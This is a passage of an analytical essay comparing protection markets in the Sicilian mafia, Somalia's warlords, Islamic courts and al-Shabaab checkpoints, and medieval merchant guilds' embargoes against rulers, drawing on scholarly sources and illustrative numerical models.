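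Heroin is a better test of Leeson and Rogers's argument, because it involved the same people. Mafiosi entered the trade on a large scale in the 1970s. It required laboratories, foreign suppliers and skilled chemists, so start-up costs were much higher than for protection. As Leeson and Rogers predict, the hierarchy mattered less here. Members worked with whomever they liked, including outsiders, and usually did not need their boss's approval.

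The timing is harder to explain for the mafia as a whole. They say that its hierarchy flattened after the 1970s, partly because of heroin. But the island-wide commission dates from 1975, and the Corleonesi took over while the heroin trade was booming. They reply that the commission dealt with protection, not drugs. This is reasonable, but drug profits probably also raised the stakes of conflict between the families and helped them fund it.

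Leeson and Rogers also recognise that a boss who can kill those who cheat can use the same power to enrich himself. The members of a family can accept that risk if they would otherwise have to compete with everyone who owns a gun. A head of the Commission posed the same risk to all the families, on a larger scale.

### Firms or brotherhoods

All these economists treat a mafia family as a kind of firm. The criminologist Letizia Paoli, who studied the statements of former members, objects that it is closer to a sworn brotherhood. A recruit takes an oath for life and promises to do whatever the group may ask, rather than agreeing to a particular job at a particular wage. Besides providing protection, families have sought political power, status and mutual aid. Leeson and Rogers themselves quote her finding that members run their own businesses and have no duty to share the proceeds with other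 families.

A defender of the economic view can reply that brotherhood helps the protection business. A lifelong oath makes a threat more credible, since the victim knows that other members will carry it out if the one who made it is in jail. An initiation ceremony also limits who can use the mafia's name. Anderson and Bandiera leave members' private dealings out of their definition of the mafia, just as a restaurant owner's other investments are no concern of McDonald's. To count protectors, we only need to know who controls the use of force in each district.

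Paoli's objection matters more when we ask why the families did not merge. Two firms merge if the combined firm is worth more, because the owners can be bought out. A mafia boss had no shares to sell. He held his position because his members supported him, and if he handed his family to another boss, he would probably lose his standing and perhaps his life. An Icelandic chieftain could sell his position and retire.

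### The wars and the Corleonesi

The first war broke out in 1962, when Palermo families quarrelled over a heroin shipment. It ended in 1963 after a car bomb meant for a boss killed seven policemen and soldiers and the government responded with mass arrests. The Commission broke up and did not return until around 1970. Calderone recalled that the mafia had no money in those years because it had spent it all on lawyers and prison costs. The families still kept their separate territories, so the local monopolies evidently did not depend on the Commission, although it may have reduced fighting between families.

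The Corleonesi came from a hill town about 35 miles from Palermo, far from the heroin money and the city's building contracts. Under Luciano Leggio and later Salvatore Riina, they secretly won over members of other families rather than trying to conquer one territory after another. In 1978 they had Gaetano Badalamenti, a leading boss, expelled from the Commission, and their ally Michele Greco became its head. In April and May 1981 gunmen killed Stefano Bontate and Salvatore Inzerillo, who led two of the strongest Palermo families. Over the next two years the Corleonesi and their allies killed hundreds of people, including relatives of their opponents who had no part in the mafia.

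The other Palermo bosses never formed the common front against an aggressor that Rothbard expected, because the Corleonesi attacked them one by one and had allies inside their families. The Commission was supposed to punish unauthorised killings, but once the Corleonesi controlled enough of its seats, they decided which killings were authorised. A smaller group without a majority would have had to defy the Commission openly.

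Customers had no part in this. A shopkeeper paid whichever boss held his street, before and after the war. Bandiera notes that even in the nineteenth century rival groups fought over territory rather than competing on price, so a landowner always dealt with one group at a time. Nozick's argument from customers' choices therefore does not explain what happened in Sicily. Lane and Tilly's argument from force comes much closer to explaining the events of 1981 to 1983.

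### A merger, a cartel or a dictatorship?

The Corleonesi never merged the families into one organisation with a common treasury and local branches that it could open or close. The districts kept their borders, the families kept their members, and bosses mostly ran their own extortion and collected their own money. But the families were no longer an ordinary cartel either. Members had once been able to outvote or at least resist one another, but Riina could now have a boss killed and choose his replacement.

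For about ten years, the Sicilian mafia was best described as a dictatorship within a cartel. One boss decided questions of war and murder in the province of Palermo, but dozens of protectors there still set their own prices and chose their own customers. His control was weaker elsewhere, especially in the east, where the Catania family under Nitto Santapaola was an ally with its own power. Pablo Escobar held a similar position among the Medellín traffickers.

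Events after Riina's fall support this reading. The families carried on in the same territories, and Leeson and Rogers cite Paoli's finding that each boss gained more freedom to decide for himself. Had the families merged, removing the head would have left branches with no tradition of working alone. In the 1980s, while the Corleonesi and their enemies were on trial, Gambetta had described the longer pattern as a "turbulent equilibrium" in which no group had subdued all the others and the mafia had not dissolved.

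The Italian state, however, had a large part in Riina's fall. The Corleonesi had killed half of Buscetta's family, and in 1984 he began to tell the judge Giovanni Falcone what he knew. The mass trial of nearly 500 suspects opened in Palermo in February 1986 and ended in December 1987 with more than 300 convictions. Prosecutors argued that the Commission's members were guilty of important murders even if they had not been present, because such murders needed the Commission's consent. Italy's highest court accepted this argument in January 1992. Bombs killed Falcone that May and his colleague Paolo Borsellino that July. Police arrested Riina in January 1993.

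We therefore cannot learn from Sicily how long a dictator would last among protectors if no government existed. He might have absorbed the families fully, or a new coalition might have overthrown him. The state made centralisation dangerous because a visible leader was an obvious target for arrest and the Commission's power became evidence against everyone who sat on it. But the state did not consistently try to destroy the families. Gambetta points out that politicians in a democracy were tempted to make deals with people who controlled votes. Pressure that was stronger on central leaders than on individual families would tend to keep protectors small and separate, even if they could have gained by merging.

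### Attempts to rebuild the Commission

After Riina's arrest, Provenzano preferred negotiation and few killings. Investigators whom Paoli quotes thought that Provenzano and three other senior men made the main decisions, though they rarely met. When Leeson and Rogers described the full Palermo Commission, it had not met since 1994. Riina remained its formal head in prison for almost 25 years, and the other bosses do not seem to have replaced him while he was alive.

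Salvatore Riina, who had headed the mafia's last Commission, died in November 2017. According to police, the heads of Palermo's districts met on 29 May 2018 and chose Settimo Mineo, an 80-year-old jeweller, to lead a new one. Police heard a mafioso describe the meeting through a microphone hidden in his car, and they arrested Mineo and 45 others that December. Unlike the informers of the 1980s, the speaker was not bargaining with prosecutors, which makes the recording valuable evidence. It suggests that the bosses still wanted a common body a generation after the last one had stopped meeting, and that they chose its head by agreement instead of fighting for the position.

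In February 2025 about 1,200 police officers carried out another operation in Palermo, with warrants for about 180 people. The suspects again came from several districts, where the mafia was still collecting protection money and selling drugs. Prosecutors said that bosses had kept in touch through encrypted phones, some smuggled into prisons, so they no longer had to meet in person. If so, the families can now coordinate without the kind of meeting that exposed the Commission in 2018.

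## Do customers move to the cheapest large protector? Somalia since 1991

Mogadishu's traders had some influence over who protected them, unlike Palermo's shopkeepers. From 2004 they paid the city's Islamic courts more and more to keep order, and in 2006 the courts drove out the warlords and took most of southern and central Somalia within about six months. This is closer to customers choosing a dominant protector than anything in Iceland or Sicily. But the courts also had to fight to win, and a foreign army removed them around the end of 2006.

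### Protection after the government fell

When the dictator Siad Barre lost power in January 1991, his army fell apart, and clan and sub-clan militias seized Somalia's ports, airstrips and roads. Their leaders, the warlords, charged a new class of traders for passage and protection. The political scientist Aisha Ahmad, in *The Security Bazaar* (2015), treats this as a market in which businesses bought security from competing protection rackets. It was expensive for a business to hire its own guards. The company that ran Mogadishu's El Ma'an port told Ahmad that it needed 1,000 soldiers and 100 armed trucks, and that security took 80% of its revenue.

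People relied on their clans and on religious courts to settle disputes. Each court had authority only over its own sub-clan. Somali customary law, called *xeer*, had mixed with Islamic law over the centuries, and the courts applied both to crimes as well as divorces. Relatives share responsibility for paying compensation when one of them kills an outsider. If they owe this compensation, a militia from the victim's side may set up a roadblock just for them and take it down when the dispute is over.

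The most visible protectors were the men at the checkpoints. Peer Schouten's *Paying the Price* traces the practice to the caravan trade of the early nineteenth century, when each clan charged for its own leg of a route. In the late 1970s, Barre's governors used checkpoints to seize crops and animals for a war with Ethiopia. After 1991, anyone with a weapon could open one. By 2004 there were reportedly 54 on the road from Mogadishu to Afgoye, a distance of about 50 kilometres. According to UN figures that Schouten reproduces, three warlords took in $7.1 million from five checkpoints in 2005, including $4.3 million from one at Afgoye. One of the three, Muse Sudi Yalahow, said he was protecting travellers from bandits and charged only a minimum fee for his expenses.

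Some economists nonetheless think that Somalis lived better without a state. In *Better Off Stateless* (2007), Peter Leeson compared 18 measures of welfare before and after 1991 and found improvement on nearly all of them. Benjamin Powell, Ryan Ford and Alex Nowrasteh, in *Somalia after State Collapse* (2008), found that Somalia had also improved relative to other African countries, so progress across the continent cannot explain all of the improvement. The main objection is that Barre's army was at war with part of the population in the late 1980s, which makes almost any later period look good by comparison. National averages also include the northern regions of Somaliland and Puntland, which set up their own governments. These studies make a fair case that having no state can be better than having a very predatory one, but they do not show whether people were better off with many protectors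 than they would have been with one.

### Why a protector for every clan could charge less

Ahmad argues that clan loyalties kept protection expensive. A warlord sold mainly to his own clan, so he had few customers to share the cost of his militia. They could not easily leave for a cheaper warlord from another clan, so he could also overcharge them. An Islamist group could sell to any Muslim, which in Somalia meant nearly everyone. It could charge each customer less, attract more customers, and lower its fees again until its rivals lost their income.

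Suppose it costs $60,000 a month to hold a district (the numbers are invented). A warlord with 200 paying businesses must charge each $300 to cover this, while a protector who serves all 600 businesses there can charge $100. Nozick's argument also relied on economies of scale, but the large agency's clients benefited from fewer disputes and defeats rather than from sharing the cost of wages and weapons among more customers.

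A large protector can save traders even more on the roads, where a truck has to pay every militia it passes. Suppose that 100 trucks a week would use a free road and that each dollar of tolls reduces that number by one. Each collector sets the toll that earns him the most, given what the others charge.

| Separate collectors on the road | Toll charged by each | Total per truck | Trucks a week | Takings of all collectors |
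|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50 | 50 | $2,500 |
| 4 | $20 | $80 | 20 | $1,600 |
| 9 | $10 | $90 | 10 | $900 |

A single collector charges a truck little more than half of what nine would charge together, yet takes in almost three times as much money, even if his soldiers cost the same as theirs. The nine do worse because each sets his toll without considering the trucks that the other eight lose as a result. They could form a cartel, agreeing on a joint toll of $50 and sharing the proceeds, but then each could gain by secretly charging more at his own checkpoint.

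Traders in Mogadishu described such losses. The regional head of Coca-Cola told Ahmad that his plant could make 285,000 cases a month but produced only about 15,000, because the checkpoints and the danger kept him out of inland markets. A trader who carried sugar from Mogadishu to Baidoa said that checkpoints on the Afgoye road added $4 or $5 to the price of a sack.

### Twelve courts become one

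Traders from the Hawiye, the dominant clan in Mogadishu, began to fund courts as early as 1994, mainly to settle business disputes. In 1999 leading traders refused to pay their clans' warlords, hired away the warlords' gunmen and placed them under the courts. Ahmad quotes another scholar, Ken Menkhaus, who called this a coup. But the courts were still too divided to defeat the warlords. In 2000 the traders backed a Transitional National Government, but the warlords ignored it, so the traders had to keep paying them. A second attempt, the Transitional Federal Government of 2004, gave seats in parliament to nearly every warlord who could have wrecked it. Many of them moved to hotels in Nairobi and left deputies in charge at home.

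The traders then paid the courts to hire young men with a religious background as neighbourhood police. The warlords allowed this as long as the courts arrested only independent bandits. Thieves soon learned to rob a shipment in the next neighbourhood and run home, where the court from the scene of the robbery could not arrest them. The same problem made disputes between clients of different agencies expensive in the earlier examples. Between 2004 and 2006 the head of one court, Sheikh Sharif, brought the city's twelve courts together in the Islamic Courts Union. The sellers of protection thus merged without their customers having to leave a small court for a large one.

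A Mogadishu importer who helped to finance the courts described to Ahmad how contributions grew. A committee of 65 elders collected them.

| Period | Contribution per district, per month |
|---|---|
| Early 2004 | $1,000 |
| End of 2004 to mid-2005 | $3,000 |
| Mid-2005 to 2006 | $10,000 |

Business leaders told Ahmad that 70% to 75% of Mogadishu's business community had contributed voluntarily to the courts by 2006. In an earlier survey by the political scientist Stig Jarle Hansen, 69% admitted to doing so. The chairman of one of the city's markets said traders could give the courts $35 for every $100 they had to pay the warlords.

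The $35 in his comparison may have been the price of removing the warlords rather than the price of protection, since Ahmad adds in brackets that it was "to remove them". As long as the warlords remained, a trader who supported the courts paid both, or $135 by his figures. But prominent traders from every sub-clan faction in the city told Ahmad that security cost them less under the courts than it had under the warlords.

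At $10,000 a month, a district gave only $120,000 a year, and it would have taken about 36 such districts to match the income of the Afgoye checkpoint alone. Rich traders may have given the courts much more in private, and young men who believed in the cause may have fought for less. If neither is true, the courts beat opponents with far more money, which would mean their unity or their soldiers' commitment mattered more than their budget.

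In 2006 the courts put their militias under a joint command linked to a militant group called al-Shabaab. Serious fighting against the warlords had begun by January, and by June the courts had driven all of them from Mogadishu. Ahmad writes that traders withheld money from the warlords, who could then no longer pay their men, many of whom joined the courts. She writes that the courts held 90% of the countryside within six months, though this figure must exclude Somaliland and Puntland. The courts replaced the many checkpoints along each main route with one, where drivers paid a fairly low fee. Transporters whom Schouten's team interviewed in 2023 said that transport costs had fallen by half, and they still thought of those months as a golden age.

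Other scholars give more weight to clan. Eleven of the twelve courts were Hawiye, and most of the leaders came from a single Hawiye sub-clan, the Ayr. Ahmad replies that the union could not have worked without other Hawiye sub-clans and communities from outside the clan. Her reply is reasonable, but a protector that united the Hawiye may have been broad enough to win Mogadishu, where the Hawiye were strongest. Her theory would be stronger if the courts had signed up many customers from other clans before June 2006.

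### What the traders said afterwards

Ahmad also tested her theory with a survey. Many of Mogadishu's traders moved to Kenya between 2007 and 2009, and in 2009 she questioned 1,003 of them in Eastleigh, a district of Nairobi. All of them had done business in Mogadishu under both the warlords and the courts. She asked when their businesses had done best.

| Arrangement | Share who said they did best under it |
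|---|---|
| Transitional National Government, 2000–04 | 54% |
| Islamic Courts Union, 2006 | 20% |
| No government at all | 16.5% |
| Transitional Federal Government, 2004–06 | 9.5% |

They also rated what they had paid for security under the warlords and under the courts, each on a five-step scale from none to very high. Holding clan, religion, education and business size constant, Ahmad estimated that people were 33% more likely to choose the courts over the government of 2000–04 for each step up in remembered payments to the warlords. For each step up in payments to the courts, they were 51% less likely to choose the courts over that government, and 72% more likely to prefer no government.

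In the whole sample, 37 people chose the courts for every 100 who chose the government of 2000–04. A one-step increase in warlords' fees would raise the 37 to about 49, and a one-step increase in the courts' fees would lower it to about 18.

Religion and clan explained much less. More than 90% agreed that a good Muslim was more likely to respect their property, but those who agreed most strongly were about half as likely to choose the courts. Neither support for Islamic law nor trust in one's own clan made a clear difference. Owners of larger businesses liked the courts more than owners of small ones did. Ahmad learned in interviews that the wealthiest had paid the warlords the most and had more money to spend on changing things.

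But the survey has serious weaknesses. People were recalling fees from three to five years earlier, and an invasion had since driven many of them abroad. Traders who had prospered under the courts might remember the fees as low for that reason. Ahmad asked people when they had done best because this was safer than asking whom they had supported. But traders who paid lower fees would naturally have earned more, so the answers are better evidence that fees affected profits than that low fees led traders to support the courts.

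The most puzzling result is that 54% did best under a government that protected nobody, at a time when traders were still paying the warlords. Ahmad mentions that the new government raised confidence and attracted investment, that the world economy was doing well when it took office, and that the crackdown on money transfers from Somalis abroad came only after September 2001. Many people were probably judging business conditions in general, which would make the survey weaker evidence about protection than it seems. The courts also had only about six months to make anyone richer. A fairer comparison is between the courts and the government that the warlords had joined, and twice as many people chose the courts.

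### When the customers could no longer leave

The traders lost their influence as soon as the courts had won. The importer who described the contributions said that in 2006 they became a tax everybody had to pay. The courts also acted against the trade in cigarettes and in qaat, a mild narcotic leaf that many Somalis chew. The owner of a large cigarette business had been one of the courts' main financiers, but he could not get the policy changed. He told Ahmad that he could not stop supporting the courts, because they were "a power to be reckoned with".

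Before 2006, a trader who disliked the courts could have stopped contributing and made terms with a warlord. Once the warlords had gone, he had nobody else to pay. Friedman expected protectors to behave well because their customers could leave, but customers in Mogadishu used that freedom to help one protector win, and so lost it. Each trader had good reason to contribute, since he wanted lower fees and could not stop the merger by withholding his money.

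Olson would expect a secure ruler not to raise fees at once, and the courts do not seem to have done so, though they had little time to. The cigarette trader's complaint was about a different problem, which is that even a ruler who taxes moderately can ban a customer's business.

### Why no single protector followed

Around the start of 2007, an Ethiopian army with American support defeated the courts and installed the Transitional Federal Government in Mogadishu. The army thereby reversed Somalia's consolidation, unlike the foreign king who had completed Iceland's. Several of the old warlords returned with the new government and brought back their checkpoints. There were 238 checkpoints six months later and 336 within another year.

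The invasion also strengthened al-Shabaab, the most radical part of the defeated movement. Its commanders continued the war, recruited foreign fighters and refused to follow Sheikh Sharif when he made peace with the government in 2009. By 2010 they held most of the countryside and earned tens of millions of dollars from the port of Kismayo. They copied the courts' system of one moderate payment per journey and removed other checkpoints, which at first made them popular with road users.

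Between 2011 and 2014, African Union troops, the Somali army and clan militias took most of the towns from al-Shabaab. The group kept much of the land between them and raised its road taxes to make up for the lost income. Government campaigns against it relied on militias that were not properly paid, so the militias often replaced one al-Shabaab checkpoint with several of their own. In June 2023, militiamen in Beledweyne put up checkpoints on the main roads, saying the regional authorities had not supported them.

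The history of a single road junction outside Mogadishu, known as Ex-Control Afgoye, illustrates how often the protectors changed.

| Period | Who held the checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Until 1990 | Barre's government |
| 1991 to the late 1990s | Independent militias of one Hawiye sub-clan |
| Late 1990s to 2006 | A militia of another sub-clan, under the warlord Osman Atto |
| Mid-2006 to December 2006 | The Islamic Courts Union |
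| 2007 | Police under a former warlord, an enemy of Atto |
| Early 2009, briefly | Al-Shabaab |
| Since May 2009 | The Somali army, together with clan militiamen |

Konrad and Skaperdas predicted lasting, wasteful rivalry of this sort, but in their model the lords fund it with what they take from the peasants. In Somalia, foreign governments have funded much of the rivalry. The United States alone has spent an estimated $3.6 billion on African Union missions there since 2007, according to a Foreign Policy report summarised in allAfrica's *Al-Shabab Remains Stronger Than Ever After Two Decades of Peacekeeping in Somalia* (2026). Without that money, one side might have beaten the other long ago.

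In the north, Somaliland declared independence in 1991, and Puntland has run its own administration since 1998. Both depend heavily on taxing trade, though somewhat less than the authorities in the south. Schouten found no al-Shabaab checkpoints in either, but his data there are patchy. Puntland has its own armed opponents. Its forces have greatly weakened the local branch of Islamic State since December 2024, according to the UN Security Council's *Final report of the Panel of Experts pursuant to resolution 2713 (2023)* (2025).

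### Two toll systems on the same roads

Between October 2022 and early 2023, Schouten's team mapped 204 checkpoints on Somalia's main trade routes. Al-Shabaab ran 44 of them, or 45 by another count in the same study. Schouten attributes the rest to government forces or allied militias. These are many separate protectors, since soldiers, clan militiamen and local officials divide the money at most of these checkpoints. The researchers could not travel the roads safely, so they relied on interviews with drivers and traders.

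The table gives typical charges for a loaded vehicle. Al-Shabaab takes one payment per journey, however many of its checkpoints the vehicle passes.

| Route | Load | Government and militia checkpoints | Their total charge | Al-Shabaab checkpoints | Its charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mogadishu–Bula Hawa | 75 tonnes | 21 | $3,350 | 2 | $2,550 |
| Mogadishu–Beledweyne | 35 tonnes | 25 | $1,035 | 1 | $1,025 |
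| Kismayo–Dhobley | 75 tonnes | 6 | $400 | 4 | $1,425 |
| Jamaame–Kismayo | 2 tonnes | 9 | $23 | 7 | $35 |
| Bosaso–Beledweyne | 35 tonnes | 10 | $1,200 | 0 | $0 |

Schouten concludes that government and militia checkpoints cost more than paying al-Shabaab on most routes outside the far south. The difference is tiny on the road from Mogadishu to Beledweyne, and perhaps on the road to Bula Hawa, because Schouten elsewhere gives that route's total as $5,200, not the $5,900 in the table. On the two routes from Kismayo, al-Shabaab charges more. Its single payment favours long journeys, because a truck leaving Mogadishu pays the same whether it stops halfway or drives on to the border, while government and militia fees increase with every extra town.

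Most drivers still prefer al-Shabaab's checkpoints, mainly because they know the fee in advance. One transporter said a trip from Mogadishu to Bula Hawa brings in $11,000, of which about $6,000 goes to checkpoints and at most $1,000 is profit. If the checkpoints cost 20% more than he expected, he loses $200. If he knows the fees beforehand, he can ask a higher price or stay at home. Drivers usually have to negotiate the fee at government and militia checkpoints, and they can't budget for pop-up checkpoints.

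Bahadur (2022), in *Terror and Taxes*, studied 821 al-Shabaab receipts that 19 drivers had collected between 2015 and 2021. The group taxes the vehicle and its cargo separately. The average charge was $100 for a vehicle and about $257 for general goods, while the charge for local farm produce was usually between $2 and $10. A driver who shows his receipt passes the later checkpoints free. Bahadur found that taxes were highest on foreign trade, lower on goods moving between government-held areas, and lowest on goods entering or leaving al-Shabaab's own territory.

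Drivers do not choose al-Shabaab freely, however. Bahadur notes that the group backs its tax collection with the threat of extreme violence. It has mined bush tracks around its checkpoints, and a driver who tries to avoid the checkpoints may lose his truck or his life. The government has also punished drivers for avoiding it. In April 2017 its forces held up 60 trucks in Wanlaweyne to make them pay for having used a road through al-Shabaab's territory. Schouten adds that the people he interviewed criticised officials more readily than al-Shabaab, perhaps out of fear. The Hiraal Institute, a Somali think tank, found that truck operators were the only taxpayers in the cities who considered al-Shabaab's taxes legitimate, because they got safe passage in return.

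Traders have also avoided high tolls by switching routes. A 35-tonne truck to Beledweyne pays about $1,200 in tolls from Bosaso, in Puntland, and $2,055 from Mogadishu, though Bosaso is more than 1,000 kilometres further away. The Bosaso route is cheaper mainly because al-Shabaab has no checkpoints on it. Mogadishu transporters said that traders in Puntland and Somaliland had captured about 70% of their business towards Ethiopia, Kenya and even nearby inland towns. These customers moved to the cheaper route even though no large protector controls it and ten separate checkpoints collect the fees.

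Brokers can make the price of passage predictable without the protectors having to merge, much as a shared court would let small agencies survive in Friedman's scheme. On the road to Baidoa, a trader pays a broker before the truck leaves, and the broker uses clan connections to settle with the people running the checkpoints by phone and mobile money. But a broker has influence only with his own clan, so a long route may need several brokers.

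Enemies sometimes cooperate too. Al-Shabaab and the forces of Jubaland, the southernmost regional state, take turns at two checkpoints on the road from Jamaame to Kismayo, 15 days at a time. In effect, they run a small cartel on that road while fighting each other elsewhere.

### Control and taxation in 2026

Al-Shabaab held about 30% of Somalia's territory in March 2026, including many district capitals, according to estimates collected by the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency. In other areas that the government nominally controlled, the two governed side by side. During its advances in 2025, al-Shabaab set up new checkpoints on the roads from Mogadishu to Balcad and Afgooye, at the edge of the capital. Like Schouten, the EUAA reports that al-Shabaab charges fixed taxes, while bribes at government checkpoints vary. Clan rivalries still accounted for about 11% of violent events in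 the year to March 2026, compared with 62% for the war with al-Shabaab, according to the EUAA's *General description of the security situation in Somalia*.

The group collects money well beyond the areas it holds. At its checkpoints it records who owns each cargo, and its finance department then contacts the owners to demand an annual religious tax of 2.5% of the value of their stock. A shopkeeper near the Ethiopian border told Schouten's team that he understated his wealth and paid $250 instead of the $2,000 he would have owed. Vendors in Mogadishu's Bakara Market have paid al-Shabaab between $50 and $250 a month for years, according to African Arguments' *What Al-Shabaab Understands About Somali Authority*, even though the government holds the city. On the roads al-Shabaab does keep other militias away, but vendors in Bakara presumably pay mainly to avoid harm from al-Shabaab itself, so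 by Tilly's test their payments are closer to racketeering.

The UN Security Council's experts concluded in November 2025 that checkpoints and extortion brought in more than enough to fund al-Shabaab's insurgency. They had begun work only that September and could not visit Somalia to check this. A security analyst cited by the EUAA thinks al-Shabaab is not interested in taking Mogadishu. The group may profit more from taxing the city's businesses if it doesn't also have to pay to govern them and defend the city.

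The government still contests this income. In November 2026 its special forces carried out operations in the Middle Shabelle region against men demanding religious taxes and a share of the harvest, according to a military statement in allAfrica's *Somali Danab Commandos Launch Security Operations in Middle Shabelle Against Al-Shabaab Extortion* (2026). Foreign troops began to leave that month, according to Garowe Online's *As foreign troops withdraw from Somalia, could al-Shabab take over?* (2026). The United States had planned to stop funding the UN office that supplies the foreign troops and the Somali forces, but extended its support for a year. It pays about a quarter of the office's $500 million annual budget.

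### Price or force?

The traders began giving more to the courts before the main battles. Their contributions rose tenfold between early 2004 and the second half of 2005, and the warlords lost Mogadishu in the first half of 2006. This order supports Ahmad. But the traders kept paying the warlords for most of that time, and she does not say when they stopped. If they stopped paying a warlord only after the courts had beaten him or his neighbour, they were following the winner.

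The 1999 attempt suggests that money alone was not enough. Traders stopped paying the warlords and bought their gunmen, but the courts were still separate and the warlords survived. The courts won only after they had merged. A merger lowers traders' costs and also strengthens an army, so the 2006 victory fits both explanations.

Better records could show whether price or force better explains the courts' success. The most useful would be traders' account books showing what they paid each warlord and the courts each month. Former militiamen could say whether their wages had stopped before they changed sides. UN logistics staff counted checkpoints every few weeks from May 2006, and comparing their reports with the dates of battles might show whether checkpoints closed before the courts' soldiers arrived. If warlords lost their men without a fight in the districts that contributed most to the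 courts, price explains much of the courts' success, but if districts that gave little fell just as fast, force is the better explanation.

The toll roads allow a similar test today. Al-Shabaab's charges for large trucks on the Baidoa road roughly doubled between 2018 and 2022. Traffic counts from before and after the increase would show how much of its business depends on price, if they compared roads that have a safe alternative with roads where al-Shabaab has mined the bypasses. If al-Shabaab expands as the foreign troops leave, it will also matter whether traders in the new areas start paying it before or after its fighters arrive.

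## Can customers organise against a dominant protector? Merchant guilds

A foreign merchant in a medieval port depended on one protector, the port's ruler, just as Mogadishu's traders depended on the Islamic courts they had jointly financed once those courts took the city. But the merchant could take his goods elsewhere the next year. Many such merchants belonged to guilds, which bargained with rulers on their behalf. Unlike the chieftains, mafia families and militias in the other cases, guilds were mainly organisations of customers.

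Some guilds also provided protection themselves. They ran convoys, fortified their quarters abroad, held courts for their members and sometimes fought one another. But the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie points out in *The Economics of Guilds* that towns, princes, firms and individual merchants also organised convoys and fortifications, so merchants did not need a guild for these.

Foreign merchants needed protection. In or shortly before 1241, a Flemish merchant in Boston, England, accused an English trader of not repaying a loan. English merchants broke into the Flemings' lodgings, beat them, put six of them in the stocks and stole their silver. In 1283 King Edward I complained that such insecurity kept merchants away from England. Greif (2006), in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, adds that merchants could seldom attack a ruler who had wronged them, because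 castles gave defenders the advantage until the fifteenth century. Their main recourse was to stop trading.

### Why one merchant's boycott fails

*Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) models how merchants can use a boycott against a ruler. The ruler promises merchants safety in return for a tax. Once they have arrived, he can save money by not protecting some of them, or he can take their goods. A merchant he cheats can refuse to come back, but this deters the ruler only if losing that merchant's taxes would matter to him.

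Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ruler gains 5 by cheating one merchant. He values each year's income at 0.8 of the previous year's, so losing 1 a year for ever, starting next year, costs him 4 today.

| Merchants who come | Ruler's yearly income | Added by the last merchant | Cost of losing that merchant for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 20 | 80 |
| 50 | 800 | 8 | 32 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 4 |

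With 10 or 50 merchants, the ruler would lose more than the 5 he gains by cheating one of them, so he keeps his promise. The hundredth merchant adds little because the others already supply most of what the town wants, so the ruler profits by cheating him. But if all 100 left, the ruler would lose an average of 10 a year for each of them, or 1,000 a year, a loss worth 4,000 today. Cheating all 100 would gain him only 500. The hundredth merchant is therefore protected if all the others threaten to leave with him.

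In the general version, f(x) is the yearly value of trade when x merchants come, c is the cost of protecting each unit of that value, and τ is the tax on it. An honest ruler makes (τ − c)f(x) a year. If he cheats a small share ε of the merchants and only they leave, he saves εcf(x) at once and later loses about εγ(τ − c)xf′(x), where γ converts a yearly loss into its value today and f′(x) is the value that one more merchant adds. When the total value of trade is at its highest, one more merchant adds nothing, so f′(x) is zero and cheating always pays. If all the merchants leave when some are cheated, honesty pays as long as c is no more than γ(τ − c). With γ at 4, as in the example, and protection costing 5% of the value of trade, a tax of 6.25% is just enough to keep the ruler honest.

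Word of mouth does not solve the problem. In the example, if one friend left with the hundredth merchant, the ruler's loss would rise to about 8, enough to deter him. But when the ruler gains nothing from an additional merchant, he loses almost nothing even if several friends leave too. A single AI agent that leaves a large group may be in much the same position.

### Why merchants break a boycott

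A boycott makes the town short of goods, so the ruler has good reason to be honest with any merchant who still comes. If ten of the 100 merchants break the boycott, the tenth merchant to do so adds 20 a year to the ruler's income. The ruler would gain 5 by cheating him but lose 80, so that merchant can safely trade on his own.

Those ten merchants bring in 300 a year, which cuts the ruler's loss from 4,000 to 2,800. If he could seize goods worth 3,000, a complete boycott would stop him but this partial one would not. Greif concludes that a guild may have to both announce embargoes and punish members who break them.

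Many guilds could do this because their members had valuable rights at home, such as exemption from tolls and a monopoly of local retail trade, and would lose them if expelled. Under Flemish rules of 1240, a merchant who defied the guild could not lodge or eat with the other merchants, or sell or ship his goods with them. Genoa's city government did the work of a guild and took its embargoes just as seriously. In 1343 the Genoese merchant Tommaso Gentile fell ill on the way to China and went home through Tabriz, in Persia, which Genoa was boycotting. His father had to explain this to the city's board of overseas trade, which acquitted Tommaso because he had carried no merchandise.

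*Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2011) disputes that merchants needed a general embargo or had to punish those who broke it. In the 1994 model, a ruler who fails to protect a tenth of the merchants saves a tenth of his protection costs, even if the last tenth add almost nothing to trade. It may be more realistic to assume that protecting them also costs almost nothing. If cheating the hundredth merchant saved the ruler only 1 instead of 5, losing 4 from that merchant's boycott would deter him. With this change, a boycott by the victim alone works under the same condition as a boycott by everyone. But von der Fehr and Harbord agree that the victim's boycott fails if the ruler seizes goods instead of saving on guards. General embargoes were therefore probably most useful against confiscation.

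They also note that merchants generally used embargoes against rulers who had refused to pay compensation. They show that, in theory, if a boycott lasts until the ruler pays, merchants can have enough reason to observe it without any punishment. The guild then has to limit its membership and spread the news, but not coerce anyone. The German towns do not seem to have relied on this. When they boycotted the Russian city of Novgorod, the punishment for breaking the embargo was death and the loss of the goods.

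### The Hansa's embargoes

The German Hansa was an association of merchant guilds from about 70 core towns and about 100 smaller ones. Its merchants in Bruges, the main trading centre of northern Europe, shared an office called the Kontor, led by six aldermen from different parts of Germany. Any German merchant in the city could join. The Kontor could represent its members in Bruges, but it had no power over them in their home towns or over Germans who had not yet come to Bruges. The Germans obtained trading privileges in 1252 and boycotted Bruges three times over the next century or so.

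| Embargo | Who took part | Complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1280–82 | The Germans and most other foreign merchants, who moved to nearby Aardenburg | Maltreatment and abuse of their privileges | A new agreement, which Bruges then ignored in the Germans' case |
| 1307–09 | The Germans alone | Bruges was not keeping its agreements with them | New charters, which Bruges kept; trade grew for about 50 years |
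| 1358–60 | The Hansa towns | Bruges would not compensate them for losses in the war between England and France | Almost all of the Hansa's demands met |

The first embargo is puzzling because nearly all foreign merchants took part, yet it failed to protect the Germans. Greif explains that Bruges afterwards treated the well-organised Italians and Spaniards properly, but had learned that the Kontor could not control German merchants by itself. This is plausible, though it explains the failure after the event.

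Before the second embargo, the towns gained more control over one another. After Norwegians plundered a German ship in 1284, several German towns stopped exporting grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. When Bremen refused to join, the other towns shut its merchants out of every Kontor. Norway suffered a famine and gave way.

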